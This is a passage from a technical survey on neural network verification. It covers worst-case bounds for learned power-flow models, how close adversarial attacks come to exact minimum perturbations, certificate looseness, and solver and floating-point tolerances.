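For the AC version, Giraud and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN inside a binary search for 100 to 300 seconds. They also added quickly computed bounds on the worst violation to the training loss, so that training would lower those bounds. The table gives the largest violation of a generator's active-power limit for networks that predict every bus voltage. One unit is usually 100 MW.

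| Buses | Ordinary training: worst in test set | Ordinary training: proved bound | Training with bounds: worst in test set | Training with bounds: proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The bound of 3,820 units is about 29 times the whole grid's nominal demand, so it reflects the looseness of the method more than the behaviour of the network. Giraud and colleagues blame the time limits and loose relaxations. The new training clearly makes the networks easier to bound. It is less certain that it makes them safer, because the worst violations in the test set hardly changed, and on the 57-bus grid they rose. For that grid, the true worst case is between 0.10 and 68.89 units after ordinary training and between 0.30 and 0.73 after the new training.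 Only the second range is narrow enough to be useful, and because the two overlap, the true worst case may not have improved.

The new training succeeded most clearly on line flows. With it, the verifier proved that the 57-bus network never overloads a line within the demand range. But training also took longer, 28.3 hours instead of 19.9 on the 793-bus grid.

### Acting on a proved worst case

The solver returns both the size of the worst violation and the demand that causes it, so an engineer can add similar cases to the training data. In the study by Venzke and colleagues, the worst generator violation was at the slack generator in 18 of 35 networks. The slack generator makes up any difference between predicted generation and demand, so the errors of all the other generators can add up there.

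Since the worst inputs lie at the edge of the training range, another remedy is to train on a wider range than the network will face in use. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the input range they analysed from 60–100% of maximum load to 68–92%, without retraining, every worst-case measure on three grids fell by more than 80%. Widening the training range is hard at the top. They had avoided loads above 100% because the optimal power flow problem often had no solution there for the network to learn from.

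Generator violations are also easier to fix than other violations. An operator can cap a generator's setting, although other generators must then make up the difference. Line flows and voltages follow from the physics and can't be capped directly, so a proved bound on them is more useful.

Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, object to requiring a network to pass a worst-case test before it is used. They consider the worst case too pessimistic and computationally demanding to find, because a network can be nearly optimal on almost every demand and terrible on a few. They instead check each prediction as it is made. One network predicts a dispatch, and a second predicts a solution to the dual linear program, which gives a lower bound on the optimal cost. If the cost of the predicted dispatch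 exceeds this bound by more than a chosen tolerance, an ordinary solver takes over.

On a DC grid of 9,241 buses, this was about 925 times faster than the solver alone across 240,000 demand scenarios, with a guaranteed excess cost of at most 1%. This is a strong argument against offline verification when a solver is available as a backup. A worst-case bound is still useful when there is no time to run the solver, or when an operator must set safety margins in advance.

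### Demands and failures outside the proof

A proof for loads between 60% and 100% doesn't cover a load of 101%. It also doesn't cover a grid with a line out of service, because Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed layout. If every load varies independently within the range, the worst case may combine demands that never occur together. Their method accepts any linear constraints on demand, so an operator who knows how loads move together can exclude such combinations.

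The proof also covers only the violations included in its objective. On the 793-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues' training lowered the proved bounds but worsened the power balance at individual buses, and the share of active demand correctly met fell from 89.5% to 84.9%. Their other type of network predicts only generator settings, and a conventional power flow solver computes the remaining quantities. The solver guarantees the balance, but α,β-CROWN can't analyse its iterations, so line flows are not verified.

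A network can also predict a safe value where the real grid would break a limit. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model of AC power flow* (2026) searches for inputs where the predicted value satisfies a limit but the solution of the AC equations violates it by a set margin. Because this is an attack, finding no such input would not prove that none exists.

The same is true of a harder question that Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) study in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*. Their networks choose which power lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk, and they look for how much customer demand could go unmet after operators adjust the generators as well as they can. The inner problem, adjusting the generators, minimises unmet demand while the outer problem maximises it, so the compact trick doesn't apply.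 They relax the inner problem, replace it with its dual, which is a maximisation, and search for a local optimum. On grids of up to 118 buses, this always found more unmet demand than random sampling did, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

Current neural networks for AC optimal power flow still often violate constraints, even without a search for the worst case. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) tested several models and found no prediction that satisfied both the power-balance equations and the operating limits to within one part in a million.

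## What exact minimum perturbations show about attacks, certificates and defences

An attack gives an upper bound on the minimum adversarial perturbation and an incomplete verifier gives a lower bound, but the bounds alone aren't enough to tell which is further from the exact minimum. In the toy network with x0 = 0 and a failure level of 0.8, an attack gives an upper bound of 0.5 and the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.3. The exact minimum is 0.4, so both bounds are off by 0.1.

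Exact values are usually out of reach for large networks, but on small ones they can measure the errors of the faster methods.

### How close attacks come to the nearest failure

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, made this measurement on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. They took ten images and looked for the smallest change that would turn each into each of the nine other digits, which makes 90 searches. The Carlini–Wagner attack supplied the first upper bound in each search. It minimises

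distance + c · max(0, highest other score − target label's score),

where the second term vanishes once the target label wins. Reluplex then bisected between 0 and the attack's distance until the interval was narrower than 0.001.

With the l-infinity distance, 38 of the 90 searches finished. In these cases, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the minimum averaged 0.038. The minimum was smaller than the attack's distance by an average of 11.6% per case, and by 30% or 40% in many cases. At 40%, the attack's example is about 1.7 times as far away as the nearest failure.

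The attack had settled in local minima. When Carlini and colleagues moved its starting point slightly towards the nearest failure, gradient descent found that failure, but random moves did not help much. The attack's overestimates also clustered by image. On a second network trained to resist attacks, the minimum for one image of a 9 was 21% to 47% smaller than the distance the attack found. Agreement between repeated runs of one attack is therefore weak evidence that they have found the nearest failure.

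The 52 unfinished searches seriously weaken this evidence. The attack's distance averaged 0.063 over all 90 searches, which implies about 0.078 for those that timed out. Reluplex mostly finished the cases where a failure was close, and the attack may have done better or worse on the others. Carlini and colleagues also report a gap of 6% over all 90 searches, but for those that timed out they used the nearest failure found so far instead of the true minimum, so this figure understates the gap.

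The l1 distance was even harder. Reluplex can express an absolute value as |x| = max(0, 2x) − x, but this adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. Only 6 of the 90 searches finished.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. They used about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nine small networks per dataset. They ran seven attacks on each image, one of which only added random noise, and gave MIPVerify the distance to the nearest failure as a starting bound. The work took about 45,000 core-hours, and they published the results as a benchmark called UG100. The table shows how much the average attack distance exceeded the average minimum.

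| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient (a single step) | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| PGD (many steps, staying within the region) | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool (steps to the boundary of a linear approximation) | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel–Bethge (moves along the decision boundary) | 18.5% | 508.7% |
| Nearest failure from all seven attacks | 4.1% | 2.2% |

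Combining attacks helps because they perform poorly on different images. Removing Brendel–Bethge from the pool raised the gap on MNIST from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other attack did. Removing it also raised the gap on CIFAR-10, from 2.2% to 2.5%, even though its own perturbations there averaged 509% above the minimum. That average was partly due to its settings, and fell to 51% with 200 larger steps instead of 5,000 tiny ones.

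MIPVerify finished far more of its searches than Reluplex had, but Marro and Lombardi still left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which it had not proved the optimum. For two of the CIFAR-10 networks, they left out more than 40%.

### Attacks at a fixed limit

An attack gives a lower bound on the number of test images that fail at a given perturbation size, and a certificate gives an upper bound. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact number for several MNIST networks and compared it with the bounds from PGD and from the best certificates then published. Four of the five rows below describe convolutional networks with the same architecture and certified training, each tested at the perturbation limit it was trained for. The second row describes an adversarially trained network with two layers of 200 ReLUs.

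| Limit per pixel | Wrong with no change | Wrong under PGD | Exact | Certificate's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.1 (two layers of 200) | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

PGD was closer to the exact result than the certificate in every row, but its error grew quickly with the limit. At a limit of 0.4, almost 23% of the test images were classified correctly but had a failure within the limit. PGD missed more than two in five of these, compared with about one in nine such images at 0.1 on the same architecture.

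The misses were concentrated among images whose nearest failure lay just inside the limit. PGD starts from a random point in the region and follows the gradient, so it succeeds only if the path from that point leads to a failure. In the toy network, the output is flat below 0, so a run that starts there never moves. When the nearest failure is close to the limit, the failing inputs probably take up less of the region, perhaps only a small pocket at the edge, so fewer starting points lead to them.

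Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could make a network look safer than it is by training it so that as many of its nearest failures as possible lie just inside the limit used for testing. PGD would then miss many of them, although every one is a valid failure.

### Attacks on the largest failure

Output optimisation has received less of this kind of testing. Strong and colleagues compared the exact maxima for their taxi and ACAS Xu output problems with the results of three gradient methods: the single-step fast gradient method, PGD, and L-BFGS, which also uses earlier gradients to estimate how the function curves. L-BFGS came closest to the true maximum overall, but some gaps were substantial, especially where the true maximum was large and missing it would matter most. However, their plot combines two kinds of problem with different units, so a large gap on it isn't necessarily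 a large percentage error.

The median run took between 0.13 and 0.35 seconds, depending on the method. L-BFGS averaged 69 seconds, however, because an implementation fault made several runs very slow. Strong and colleagues concluded that these methods may often be close enough when nobody needs a guarantee, but they did not repeat the test for minimum perturbations.

### How loose the certificates are

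In most of these measurements, certificates are further from the true minimum than good attacks are. Tjeng and colleagues computed the minimum perturbation for 100 MNIST images on networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. Under the l-infinity distance, the best lower bound from four incomplete verifiers was less than half the true minimum, so a network that was safe to 0.1 would have a certificate for only about 0.05. The gap was wider on the deeper network. These networks had not been trained to suit the verifiers, and such training makes a large difference.

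One possible remedy is a better relaxation. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much this could achieve in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Many incomplete verifiers relax each layer's nonlinear function separately, and for a ReLU the tightest such relaxation is the triangle. These verifiers differ in how close they get to the bound that the triangles allow, but none can beat it. They also proved that, for ReLUs and several other functions, methods based on the dual problem have the same limit.

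In the toy network, that limit is the upper bound of 1.5 on an output whose maximum is 1.

Salman and colleagues then computed the best possible bound of this type, using the tightest LP bounds for every unit in the network. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. For ten MNIST images, PGD's upper bounds on the minimum perturbation were 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds on networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times the lower bounds on networks with certified training. For ten CIFAR-10 images, they were 1.5 to 2 times the lower bounds.

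A ratio like this could also come from a weak attack. The shares of failing test images suggest that the certificates are mainly responsible. These are the results for MNIST networks with two layers of 100 ReLUs, where the MIP solver had an hour per image:

| Training and limit | Wrong under PGD | Range proved by MIP | Upper bound, best relaxation | Upper bound, faster relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
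| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first row, at least 13% of the test images were safe even though the best relaxation could not prove it, and PGD's figure was within 3.4 percentage points of the true value. In the third row, the MIP range is too wide to tell how accurate PGD was, but the relaxation's figure was still at least 27 points too high.

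The barrier applies to a single bound computed without splitting. Branch and bound overcomes it, and constraints that cover several units together can too.

### What exact distances say about defences

An attack cannot show whether a defence has removed the nearby failures or only made them harder to find. This matters because attackers have broken many defences. Carlini and colleagues mention that seven of the defences accepted at one 2018 conference had already proved vulnerable.

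Reluplex finished 35 searches on both the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one. In those cases, adversarial training raised the average minimum perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the attack rose by almost the same factor, from 0.042 to 0.18, but the exact minimums prove that the gain does not depend on the attack. They also show that in 7 of the 35 cases adversarial training brought the nearest failure closer, by 12.8% on average.

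The factor of 4.2 is probably too high for the full set of 90. The 35 cases leave out most of the ones where the ordinary network's nearest known failure was far away, and these had less room to improve. Over all 90, the average distance to the nearest known failure rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3. These averages are not proved minimums, because both include searches that timed out, but the difference between 3.3 and 4.2 shows how much the selection of cases could matter.

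Searches on the defended network finished more than twice as often as on the undefended one, in 81 cases out of 90. Carlini and colleagues expected the opposite, because the search intervals were longer. They checked whether fewer ReLUs changed state between the original image and the adversarial one, and found no significant difference. That check compares only two points, whereas a verifier has to handle every ReLU that could change state anywhere in the region. The defended network might still have fewer of these ReLUs, which could explain why more searches finished.

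UG100 gives a reason to be mildly suspicious of comparisons based on attacks. In all six of its architectures, the pool of attacks overestimated the minimum perturbation by more after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The largest difference was on an MNIST network, where the overestimate rose from 4.5% to 8.8%. Attacks would exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training on that network, but only by about 4%.

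Marro and Lombardi also offer a theoretical explanation for the poor record of defences. An attacker has to find one nearby input that fails, and deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete. A defender has to find weights for which every nearby input is safe. Marro and Lombardi prove that this second problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, even for a single image. Under a standard conjecture, even a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly couldn't solve this one efficiently. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out a good defence for the networks people train in practice.

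They also propose using the minimum perturbation as a defence while the network is running. The system computes the minimum perturbation of each input it receives and rejects the input if that perturbation is ε or less. Suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε to get x′, which has a different label. Then x is within ε of x′ and has a different label, so the minimum perturbation of x′ is at most ε and the system rejects x′.

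The system needs exact distances to keep this guarantee without rejecting safe inputs. If it used distances found by an attack, it would accept some inputs that it should reject. Lower bounds from certificates would preserve the guarantee, but the system would also reject some safe inputs, perhaps many, given how loose certificates are.

Another option, which takes less computation, is to correct the attack's distance. In UG100, a straight line predicted the minimum from the attack pool's distance with an average R² of 0.992 for MNIST and 0.997 for CIFAR-10 (1 would be a perfect fit). Marro and Lombardi also fitted lines that only 1% of the true minima should fall below. On held-out MNIST images, close to 1% did for every network, but on one CIFAR-10 network the average was 4.1%. Such a correction is a statistical estimate for similar images. Fitting it requires exact minima for the same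 network, so it can't be used on networks too large to solve exactly, where it would be most useful.

### Searching outwards, and searching on a grid

GeoCert, the method in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019), finds the minimum without bisection or mixed-integer programming by searching the flat-sided cells of a ReLU network directly. It starts in the cell that contains x0 and lists that cell's faces in order of distance, including any face where the label changes. It then repeatedly takes the nearest face on the list. If the label changes there, the distance to that face is the minimum perturbation size. Otherwise, GeoCert enters the cell on the other side and adds that cell's faces to the list.

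If x0 = 0.1 in the toy network and the failure level is still 0.8, the search starts in the cell from 0 to 0.5, where the output reaches 0.8 at x = 0.4. The nearest face is x = 0, at distance 0.1, so the search next enters the flat cell on the left, which has no failure. The next nearest boundary is the failure boundary at x = 0.4, so the minimum perturbation is 0.3, and the search never enters the cell above 0.5.

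The search takes faces off the list in order of distance, so it still has a proved lower bound if it stops early. It also avoids everything further away than the answer. However, the number of cells within that distance may be enormous when an image has hundreds of pixels.

Another option is to accept an error of known size. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) searches only a grid of inputs. The faster the network's outputs can change, the finer the grid must be to ensure that no label flips unnoticed between its points. With a fine enough grid, the distance to the nearest failing grid point exceeds the true minimum by at most half a grid step.

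In the toy network the slope is never steeper than 2. With x0 = 0 and grid points 0.15 apart, moving half a step changes the output by at most 0.15. The output is 0.6 at x = 0.3, so every input up to 0.375 is safe. The first failing grid point is 0.45, where the output is 0.9. The minimum perturbation therefore lies between 0.375 and 0.45, and its true value is 0.4. The grid guarantees these bounds, but the number of points in a full grid grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and a network whose outputs can change quickly needs a finer grid.

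### From small networks to large ones

All the exact distances above come from small networks. UG100's networks have between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and only one of its six architectures has more than one hidden layer. With ordinary training, its CIFAR-10 networks classify only 48% to 56% of test images correctly. Within this narrow range of sizes, attacks were no less accurate on larger networks. The largest MNIST network had the smallest gap, 1.5% after ordinary training. It is not safe to assume that this pattern holds for networks with dozens of layers.

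For large networks, researchers can compare attacks only with each other. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. A score of 100 means that an attack always matched the smallest perturbation found by any attack. On CIFAR-10, under the l-infinity distance, two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adapts its step size, scored 97.5 and 97.6.

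These scores could be high even if every attack were far from the true minimum, because a nearby failure that all the attacks miss has no effect on the score. The results on small networks offer some reassurance, since a varied pool of attacks came within a few per cent of the minimum there. The pool in *AttackBench* is also much larger, although many of its attacks are similar gradient methods and may miss the same failures.

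The ranking of individual attacks does not carry over well from UG100 to *AttackBench*. DeepFool was the best single attack on UG100's CIFAR-10 networks, but one implementation of it scored only 46.8 in *AttackBench*, among the worst results for the l-infinity distance. The reason may be tuning rather than network size. Marro and Lombardi tuned their attacks by hand over about three months, while Cinà and colleagues used default settings for nearly all of theirs. Details of the code can matter just as much. On ImageNet, the original implementation of APGD scored 39.1, while another library's version, which used a different loss function, scored 97.

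Carlini and colleagues argue that it is still useful to test defences on small networks, because a defence that doesn't work on a large dataset probably doesn't work on a small one either, and an exact test on the small one should expose it. This is reasonable for defences that merely confuse attacks, but a defence that works on larger networks could fail the test because the network is too small. Earlier work had found adversarial training effective for networks with enough capacity, which a network with fewer than 100 hidden units may lack. It is also hard to generalise from a success, because a defence that moves failures further away in a small network might only hide them in a larger one.

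## How far a reported optimum can be trusted

A verifier computes an exact distance or a proved worst case by solving a precise mathematical problem to within some tolerance, using rounded arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its numbers too, and the mathematical problem may not match the risk the engineer is worried about. Computational hardness also limits what any fast method can guarantee.

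### Stopping tolerances

Most optimisers stop when the incumbent and the proved bound are close enough, but how that threshold is defined varies between tools. By default, the MIP solver Gurobi stops when the gap is at most 0.01% of the incumbent's value, according to its *MIPGap* reference page. MarabouBin stopped when its interval was narrower than 0.0001, whatever the size of the answer.

The difference between an absolute and a relative tolerance matters when the optimum is small. Strong and colleagues found a minimum perturbation of 0.048 for one MNIST image and 0.001 for another. An absolute interval of 0.0001 is about 0.2% of the larger value but 10% of the smaller one. A relative gap of 0.01% would determine the smaller value to within 0.0000001, but Gurobi normally allows constraint violations of up to 0.000001, so the last digits would be unreliable.

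The gap is only an upper bound on the error, so the actual error may be much smaller. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* explains that the solver sometimes finds the exact optimum early, while the gap is still 40%, and spends the rest of the run proving that it is optimal. In other runs a better solution exists within the remaining gap, and the engineer can't tell which has happened.

### What is left after a timeout

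Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, since it settles only some queries. An optimiser that runs out of time may still have learned something useful. Here is what each method could report if it stopped early on the toy network, whose true maximum is 1:

| Method | What it reports | Toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | The current interval | 0.75 to 1.125, after two queries |
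| MIP solver | Incumbent and bound | 1 and 1.5, before any split |
| ZoPE | Incumbent and bound | 1 and 1.25, after one cut |
| MarabouOpt, as published | "Timeout" | No number |

A partial answer can be enough. If the specification only requires the output to stay below 1.3, ZoPE's bound of 1.25 already proves that it does.

A partial answer can also provide very little information. If every bisection query times out, the interval is no narrower than when the search started. A MIP solver may time out without finding an incumbent (a feasible solution), although its bound is still useful.

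### Tolerances inside the solver

LP and MIP solvers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so they have to accept solutions that are slightly wrong. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver treats a variable as an integer if it is within 0.00001 of an integer. In the MIP encoding of a ReLU, a large bound multiplies the 0/1 switch, so it also multiplies any such error in the switch.

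Suppose a ReLU's input is −5, so its true output is 0, but the only known bounds on the input are −1,000,000 and 1,000,000. The encoding includes the constraint

y ≤ 1,000,000·a,

where a is the switch. The solver may set a = 0.00001 and count it as 0. The output y can then be as large as 10, and the unit's other three constraints allow this as well. If the next layer multiplies y by 2, the solver's output is wrong by 20. With bounds of −10 and 10, the same tolerance allows y to reach only 0.0001. Bound tightening therefore makes the answer more accurate as well as quicker to find.

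An error of this kind adds false solutions without removing true ones, so it tends to make the reported maximum too high. Running the returned input through the real network exposes the mistake. This check takes almost no time, so engineers should always do it, but it can't restore branches that the search wrongly discarded. If the false incumbent was 20, the solver may have dropped a branch containing a real failure of 15. The bound of 20 would still be correct, but the search would have missed the worst real failure.

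*Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* found wrong decisions of this type in the open-source solver SCIP.

 

The same 2024 analysis found that the vast majority of SCIP's decisions were correct even in exact arithmetic, and that a stricter tolerance removed only some of the errors.

Rounding can also dangerously make the solver ignore some real behaviour. If it turns a unit's largest possible input from slightly above 0 to slightly below, the solver treats the unit as always inactive. The effect is usually tiny, but the output doesn't show its size. Gurobi acknowledges that it can't mathematically prove that the solution it returns for a MIP is optimal.

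### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a perfect solver would analyse an ideal network that computes in exact arithmetic. A real network rounds after each operation, so its output depends on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and subtracting 100 leaves 0, but subtracting first gives 100 − 100 + 0.4 = 0.4. Different software and chips add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

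Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point error can make a network misclassify images that a verifier has proved it classifies correctly. They dimmed MIPVerify's test images, drawn from MNIST and CIFAR-10, until the verifier could only just prove them safe, then looked for nearby images that the running network misclassified. They tried 64 images on each of five implementations of the same networks and found a contradiction in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation that used a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these, and the other four for 8 to 18 each.

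Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove. For these images, a minute error reverses the verdict but barely changes the worst-case margin, the smallest lead of the correct label over any other. An optimiser reports that margin instead of only a yes or no, so an engineer can see whether a proof holds by 0.3 or by 0.0000001.

Jia and Rinard warn against simply leaving a margin for rounding error, for example by claiming safety for perturbations up to 0.09999 after a proof for 0.1. Without a proved bound on that error, nobody knows how large the margin must be.

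Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, provides such a limit for one kind of certificate. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the lead of one label over another can change as the input changes. If the lead is greater than L·ε, no input within ε can reverse it in exact arithmetic. Murray's certificate requires

lead > L·ε + (the most that rounding can change the lead anywhere in the region).

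The same idea would work for output optimisation. If the proved maximum is 1 and rounding can add at most 0.001, the deployed network's output never exceeds 1.001.

Murray also measured how much rounding matters without the extra term. On three ordinary image networks, a search found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. It found none for test images at the radii normally used for these networks. When an attacker could choose the weights, the search disproved up to 7.9% of the certificates at the normal radii, although the networks had lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, likewise built networks for which MIPVerify gave wrong answers with three different solvers.

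Rounding is probably a minor concern for a network that the engineer trained, unless the result is very close to the limit. But a proof that ignores rounding offers little protection if the network came from an untrusted supplier.

Another approach is to verify the network's floating-point code directly, but general software verifiers often give wrong verdicts or none. In one configuration tested in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the verifier CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones on 912 problems. Another verifier, ESBMC, gave no wrong verdicts but left 750 problems undecided.

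### Exact arithmetic and checkable proofs

Computing with exact fractions removes the solver's rounding errors. Every floating-point weight is a fraction, so an exact solver can use the network's weights unchanged. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) introduced an exact mode for MIPs. This mode does much of the computation in floating-point arithmetic, always rounding in the safe direction, and uses exact fractions where this isn't enough.

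SCIP can also write out a proof for a separate program to check. For the toy network, such a proof would show that 2a − 3b never exceeds 1:

1. If the first unit is inactive, a = 0. Since b ≥ 0, the output is at most 0.
2. If it is active, a = x. The second unit always satisfies b ≥ x − 0.5, and doubling this gives 2x − 2b ≤ 1. Adding −b ≤ 0 gives 2x − 3b ≤ 1.
3. The unit is either inactive or active, so the output is at most 1 in every case.

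The checker only has to confirm that the arithmetic is correct and that the cases cover everything. It does not need to repeat the search or rely on SCIP's code, and one available checker is formally verified. A verifier that splits on ReLUs could produce the same kind of proof, because it closes each branch with linear inequalities like these.

On a standard set of MIPs with a two-hour limit, the exact mode was roughly ten times slower than the default mode and solved 161 problems, compared with 342. These were general problems, so the slowdown for neural networks could be quite different. SCIP's proof also leaves out the simplifications SCIP makes before the search.

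Jia and Rinard identify two further reasons a reported optimum may be wrong. If the bounds on any ReLU are unsound, the solver will find the exact optimum of the wrong optimisation problem. An exact answer also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, which the common deep-learning libraries did not offer. An engineer can address the second problem by adding a rounding limit like Murray's, or by using a quantised network, whose whole-number arithmetic the verifier can reproduce exactly.

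### What no fast method can guarantee

Since exact optimisation can take exponential time, it would help to have a fast method whose answer was always within a known factor of the truth. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved a limit on this for the l1 distance. Let r0 be the true minimum perturbation and r the lower bound that an algorithm proves. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee

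r0 / r ≤ (1 − o(1))·ln n

for every ReLU network with n units. The term o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows.

For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9.2. The theorem concerns growing n, not any single size, but the figure shows roughly how weak a guarantee it rules out. Even a guarantee that the true minimum is at most about nine times the proved bound would be too strong.

The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element. Set cover was already known to be hard to approximate to within a factor of about ln n, and Weng and colleagues translate it into a question about a network. Under a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, they also rule out some algorithms that take longer than polynomial time.

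This is a worst-case result, and it covers only the l1 distance. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' own fast methods gave lower bounds within a factor of two or three of the exact minimum and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. This is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out a guarantee that holds for all networks.

An engineer can judge a particular result by comparing the certified distance with the distance to the nearest failure that an attack finds. The engineer needs both numbers for every result, because a method that was accurate on one set of networks may be much less accurate on the next.

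### Whether the distance matches the disturbance

The solver also takes the distance, the region and the objective as given. Tjeng and colleagues describe the distance as a measure of how similar two images look, but the usual distances measure this badly. Here are three changes to a 784-pixel image, with brightness from 0 to 1:

| Change | l-infinity | l1 | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel becomes 0.1 brighter | 0.1 | 78.4 | 784 |
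| One white pixel fails and turns black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A white line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide moves sideways by one pixel | 1 | 40 | 40 |

A person would barely notice that the line had moved, yet the change has the largest possible l-infinity distance, the same as swapping black and white throughout the image. The brightening is the largest change in l1 distance but the smallest in l-infinity distance, and the failed pixel is the smallest in l1 distance.

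A very small minimum perturbation may also be physically impossible. The smallest change to a pixel in an ordinary 8-bit image is one brightness level, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Strong and colleagues found a minimum perturbation of 0.001. This is correct for a network that accepts any real number, but it is less than one brightness level, so no 8-bit camera could produce the image.

For inputs other than images, the units matter, because an error of 1 could mean one metre or one degree. An engineer can divide each change by the error expected from that sensor, which keeps the constraints linear. With expected errors of 10 metres and 2 degrees, a minimum perturbation of 1.5 would mean that some sensor has to be wrong by at least 1.5 times its expected error (15 metres or 3 degrees) before the network fails.

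### Modelling the disturbance directly

Another remedy is to optimise over the cause of the disturbance instead of the pixels. Suppose the light can fall to half its normal level. A white pixel then changes from 1 to 0.5, so an l-infinity region that includes this change needs a radius of 0.5. But every image is within 0.5 of a uniform grey one. Two images with different labels would both have that grey image in their regions, so no network could give the correct label throughout both regions.

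A single brightness factor s can model a change in lighting, in place of a separate change to each pixel. The image is s·x0, with s between 0.5 and 1, and an extra linear layer in front of the network can compute it. The optimiser then has one input instead of 784. It can find the worst output over the range of lighting, or the smallest loss of light that causes a failure. A result such as "the network first fails when the light drops by 30%" is also much easier to compare with real conditions than an l-infinity distance of 0.03.

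Camera position is harder to model because pixel values do not change linearly as the camera moves. One option is an image generator like the one in the aircraft-taxiing experiment with ZoPE.

The l-infinity distance still has one important advantage. Its guarantee covers every disturbance up to the stated size, including those that nobody thought to model, whereas a proof about dimming does not cover fog. An engineer can combine the two approaches by allowing a range of lighting and a small arbitrary error in each pixel, with the size of the error based on how far the model's images differ from real photographs. However, this makes every pixel an input again.
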